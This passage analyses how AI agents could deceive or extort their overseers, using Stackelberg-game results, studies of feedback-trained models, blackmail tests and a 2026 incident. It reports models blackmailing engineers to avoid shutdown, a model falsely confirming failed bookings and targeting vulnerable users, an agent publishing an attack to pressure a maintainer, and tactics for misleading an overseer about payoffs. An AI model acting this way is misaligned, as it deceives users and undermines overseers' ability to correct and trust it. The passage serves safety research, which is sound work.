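Pretending can also help both sides. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, and it also holds in the original oversight case. Suppose the overseer commits in advance to how often it will grant latitude. A truthful agent always works partly for itself, so the overseer never grants latitude and both earn 1. If the agent acts as if full work under latitude were worth 5.1 to it rather than 3, the overseer learns that it will work fully as long as it has latitude at least 10 times in 11. The overseer then earns 3.18 and the agent 2.73, and an agent that kept up the pretence forever would in practice be cooperative.

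The false payoffs may come from the agent's owner. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who tell a no-regret learning program what they want and let it play for them. In one game, a user whose program would earn 2 with truthful instructions can get close to 3.5 by misstating a payoff, because the other side's program adapts to the misinformed one. This can backfire when everyone does it. In an example with two competing firms, each understates its production costs to its own program, and each firm's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/50.

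### Countermeasures

The overseer in the example went wrong by always using the rule that looked best after the tests. Gan and colleagues propose that it instead commit in advance to a policy that specifies which rule it will adopt for each set of payoffs it might infer. For example, it could announce that if the agent seems to value both tasks equally, it will review A 50% of the time and B 49%. An agent that really valued them equally would then choose B, so the pretender must also choose B to keep up the pretense. It gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it gets by being truthful.

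This deters one lie but not others close to it. An agent that behaved as if A were worth 1.1 could still gain about 1.43. The overseer needs a policy that covers every type of agent it might face. For security games with a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues give an efficient way to compute the best such policy. In general Stackelberg games, Gan, Xu and colleagues show that finding even a near-optimal policy is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the overseer can choose its rule at random from a set and uses only policies under which the agent does best by being truthful.

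Randomizing can also help an overseer that has no list of types. When the agent seems indifferent between tasks, the overseer can randomly nudge it toward one of them by slightly changing how often it reviews each. In the example, a pretender would end up on A half the time and on B the other half, gaining 1 on average. It would still gain more by lying than by being truthful, but the advantage would fall from 0.75 to 0.25.

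In simulations on random games, leaders that ignored deception usually lost little. They lost much more when the follower could use its most profitable pretense, which is to imitate a type whose interests are directly opposed to the leader's.

The overseer could also wait before using what it learns. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers a follower that values each later round at a fraction γ of the one before. If the leader ignores the last D rounds when choosing its action, misleading it can't benefit the follower until D rounds have passed. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the follower will therefore give up at most γ^D/(1 − γ) now to mislead the leader. For a delay of 50 rounds, this limit is about 0.05 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99 it is about 60, which has no effect because the follower can lose at most 1 in a round. Delay works if the agent is impatient,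 but we have little basis for assuming that an AI system would be.

These results mostly concern what a follower could do in the worst case. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) instead looks at the average case and finds that a leader that starts without information can learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games.

### Update speed decides who leads

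The overseer leads in these models because it keeps each rule in place long enough for the agent to respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that which side leads depends on how often each side updates. If one side updates much faster, it finishes adapting to the other's last choice before the other moves again. The slower side therefore does best by choosing with that response in mind, which in effect makes it the leader.

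In Zrnic and colleagues' running example, spammers try to get past an email filter. If the filter stays the same for months, the spammers adapt to it. If the company retrains it every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, they do better by choosing emails that will make the retrained filter favorable to them. The paper also cites a study of ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

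Leading can be bad for the overseer. In one of their models, people alter their data to raise the score that a decision-maker predicts for them. With one choice of parameters, they can shift their data by up to 2 units:

| Who leads | Size of the shift | Decision-maker's avoidable loss | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| People | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the people lead, they limit how far they shift their data, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker rely less on the data. Both sides end up better off, but this advantage disappears if people can shift their data by at most 1 unit.

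Updating faster therefore does not necessarily give an overseer of an AI system more control. A team that adjusts permissions every day to suit a model whose weights stay fixed for months is in the follower's position, where an extortionist would want it. The overseer is in the leader's position if it sets a policy for a year while the agent adapts in every conversation.

However, the slower side can exploit the other only if it chooses its behavior for the reaction it will produce, and a model's weights may stay fixed for reasons that have nothing to do with its overseers. Individual moves can be fast as long as the rule behind them changes slowly, as with Brown and MacKay's pricing algorithm.

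### Models trained on user feedback

Experiments show that training can teach a language model to influence the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They updated the model on the new ratings after each round of conversations until user satisfaction stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking help, advice on risky actions and political questions.

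The model behaved well in almost all cases before training, but learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed and users reacted badly when told, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In the advice setting, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions, because users who took those actions gave better ratings afterward.

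Most real users would probably not reward bad advice in a therapy-like conversation, so in another version of that experiment only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This makes pooled information less useful to an overseer. A reviewer who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the affected group.

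The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did not reduce the harm much, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model then discouraged users from booking.

This is not extortion, because the model gave users what they would reward and never withheld its work to win a concession. In the advice setting, the model did steer what users did to get better ratings later, but only over two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found training too unstable to produce more harm than shorter horizons did. An extortionist would need to plan much further ahead.

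The users were simulated and never changed how they gave ratings, so the experiment could not show whether real people would learn to resist. A paid annotator would be harder to target than a user, because the model normally has no information about the annotator who will rate it.

Later studies have tested newer models without training them to manipulate. *CogManip* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 hidden goals, such as steering the user toward an option or making the user more dependent. The model shifted toward emotional control, which weakens a user's resistance more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the US, the UK and India. They measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people change their beliefs or behavior. Studies of extortion need a similar distinction, because an agent can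 apply pressure without getting compliance.

A model's record of manipulation in one task may be weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six frontier models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments and ranked the models by how often they manipulated. The rankings in different environments were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. Instructions and binding incentives had the most effect when models had a reason to misrepresent what they would do later, while task difficulty mattered most when they had a reason to misrepresent facts. Threats and promises are claims about later actions, so tests of factual honesty may be a poor guide to whether an agent would make them in bad faith.

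### The blackmail tests and their follow-ups

In 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which AI models from many developers acted as agents and faced fictional ethical dilemmas. In the best-known scenario, models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its follow-up research, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this scenario.

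In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. They think the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

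The researchers then compared remedies, using the average rate of misbehavior on three tests, one of them the blackmail test:

| Training data | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | 3% |

A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the last of these. It also did better on a broader assessment of the model's behavior.

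A perfect score on the blackmail test needs careful interpretation because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but no other released models, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than later models. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out catastrophic autonomous action by its models.

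The operator's instructions can matter as much as the model. *From 8B to Frontier*, a forum post, cites an earlier finding that permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of a small model, Ministral 8B, from 18% to 68%. The post extends the blackmail test to 22 models and about 7,000 responses.

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in more recent models from six developers. In one simulated run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. The victim was a third party, and the agent was doing what its user wanted. The researchers deliberately searched for striking failures, so their results do not show how common such behavior is in ordinary use.

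### Why a threat is not an enforced payoff relation

The blackmail tests measure how often a model makes a threat. The engineers are fictional, so the tests cannot show whether a real person would give in or whether the model would gain anything. A threat rate of 96% is therefore not evidence of compliance, profit, or enforcement in Press and Dyson's sense.

In repeated interaction, an extortionist enforces its demands over many periods and can keep responding to refusals for as long as the relationship lasts. But in the blackmail scenario, the engineers make one decision, about one shutdown. If they refuse, the agent can carry out its threat once, and then it has nothing left to bargain with.

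Repeating the threat would not by itself make it an extortionate strategy, because a blackmailer who collected 1 point every period would take the same amount whether the victim had gained 2 points or 10. A blackmailer can also profit while leaving the victim far worse off than if they had never met, whereas an extortionist gains only when the overseer gains too.

A threat and an extortionate strategy also call for different responses. An engineer who receives a threat knows about it at once and can report it, and the developer can then stop or retrain the model. An overseer facing an extortionate strategy would have to infer it from the record of the agent's work alone.

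### Has an AI system extorted its overseer?

No documented case appears to show an AI system extorting an overseer over a sustained period. The nearest real incident, which the AI Incident Database dates to February 11, 2026, involved a single act of pressure. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026), Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

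The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He had switched the agent between several AI models, so it may not have had one stable strategy.

Shambaugh counts as an overseer here because he decided whether to accept the agent's work. Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce him into changing his decision. But the agent attacked after one refusal, it did not make the quality of its later work depend on his later decisions, and nothing in the incident tied its gains to his.

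To document sustained extortion, researchers would need records from many periods showing that the agent's work depended on the overseer's earlier decisions, that the overseer granted more freedom as a result, and that the agent gained a disproportionate share. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because an extorted overseer might notice only that the agent works better when it has more freedom.
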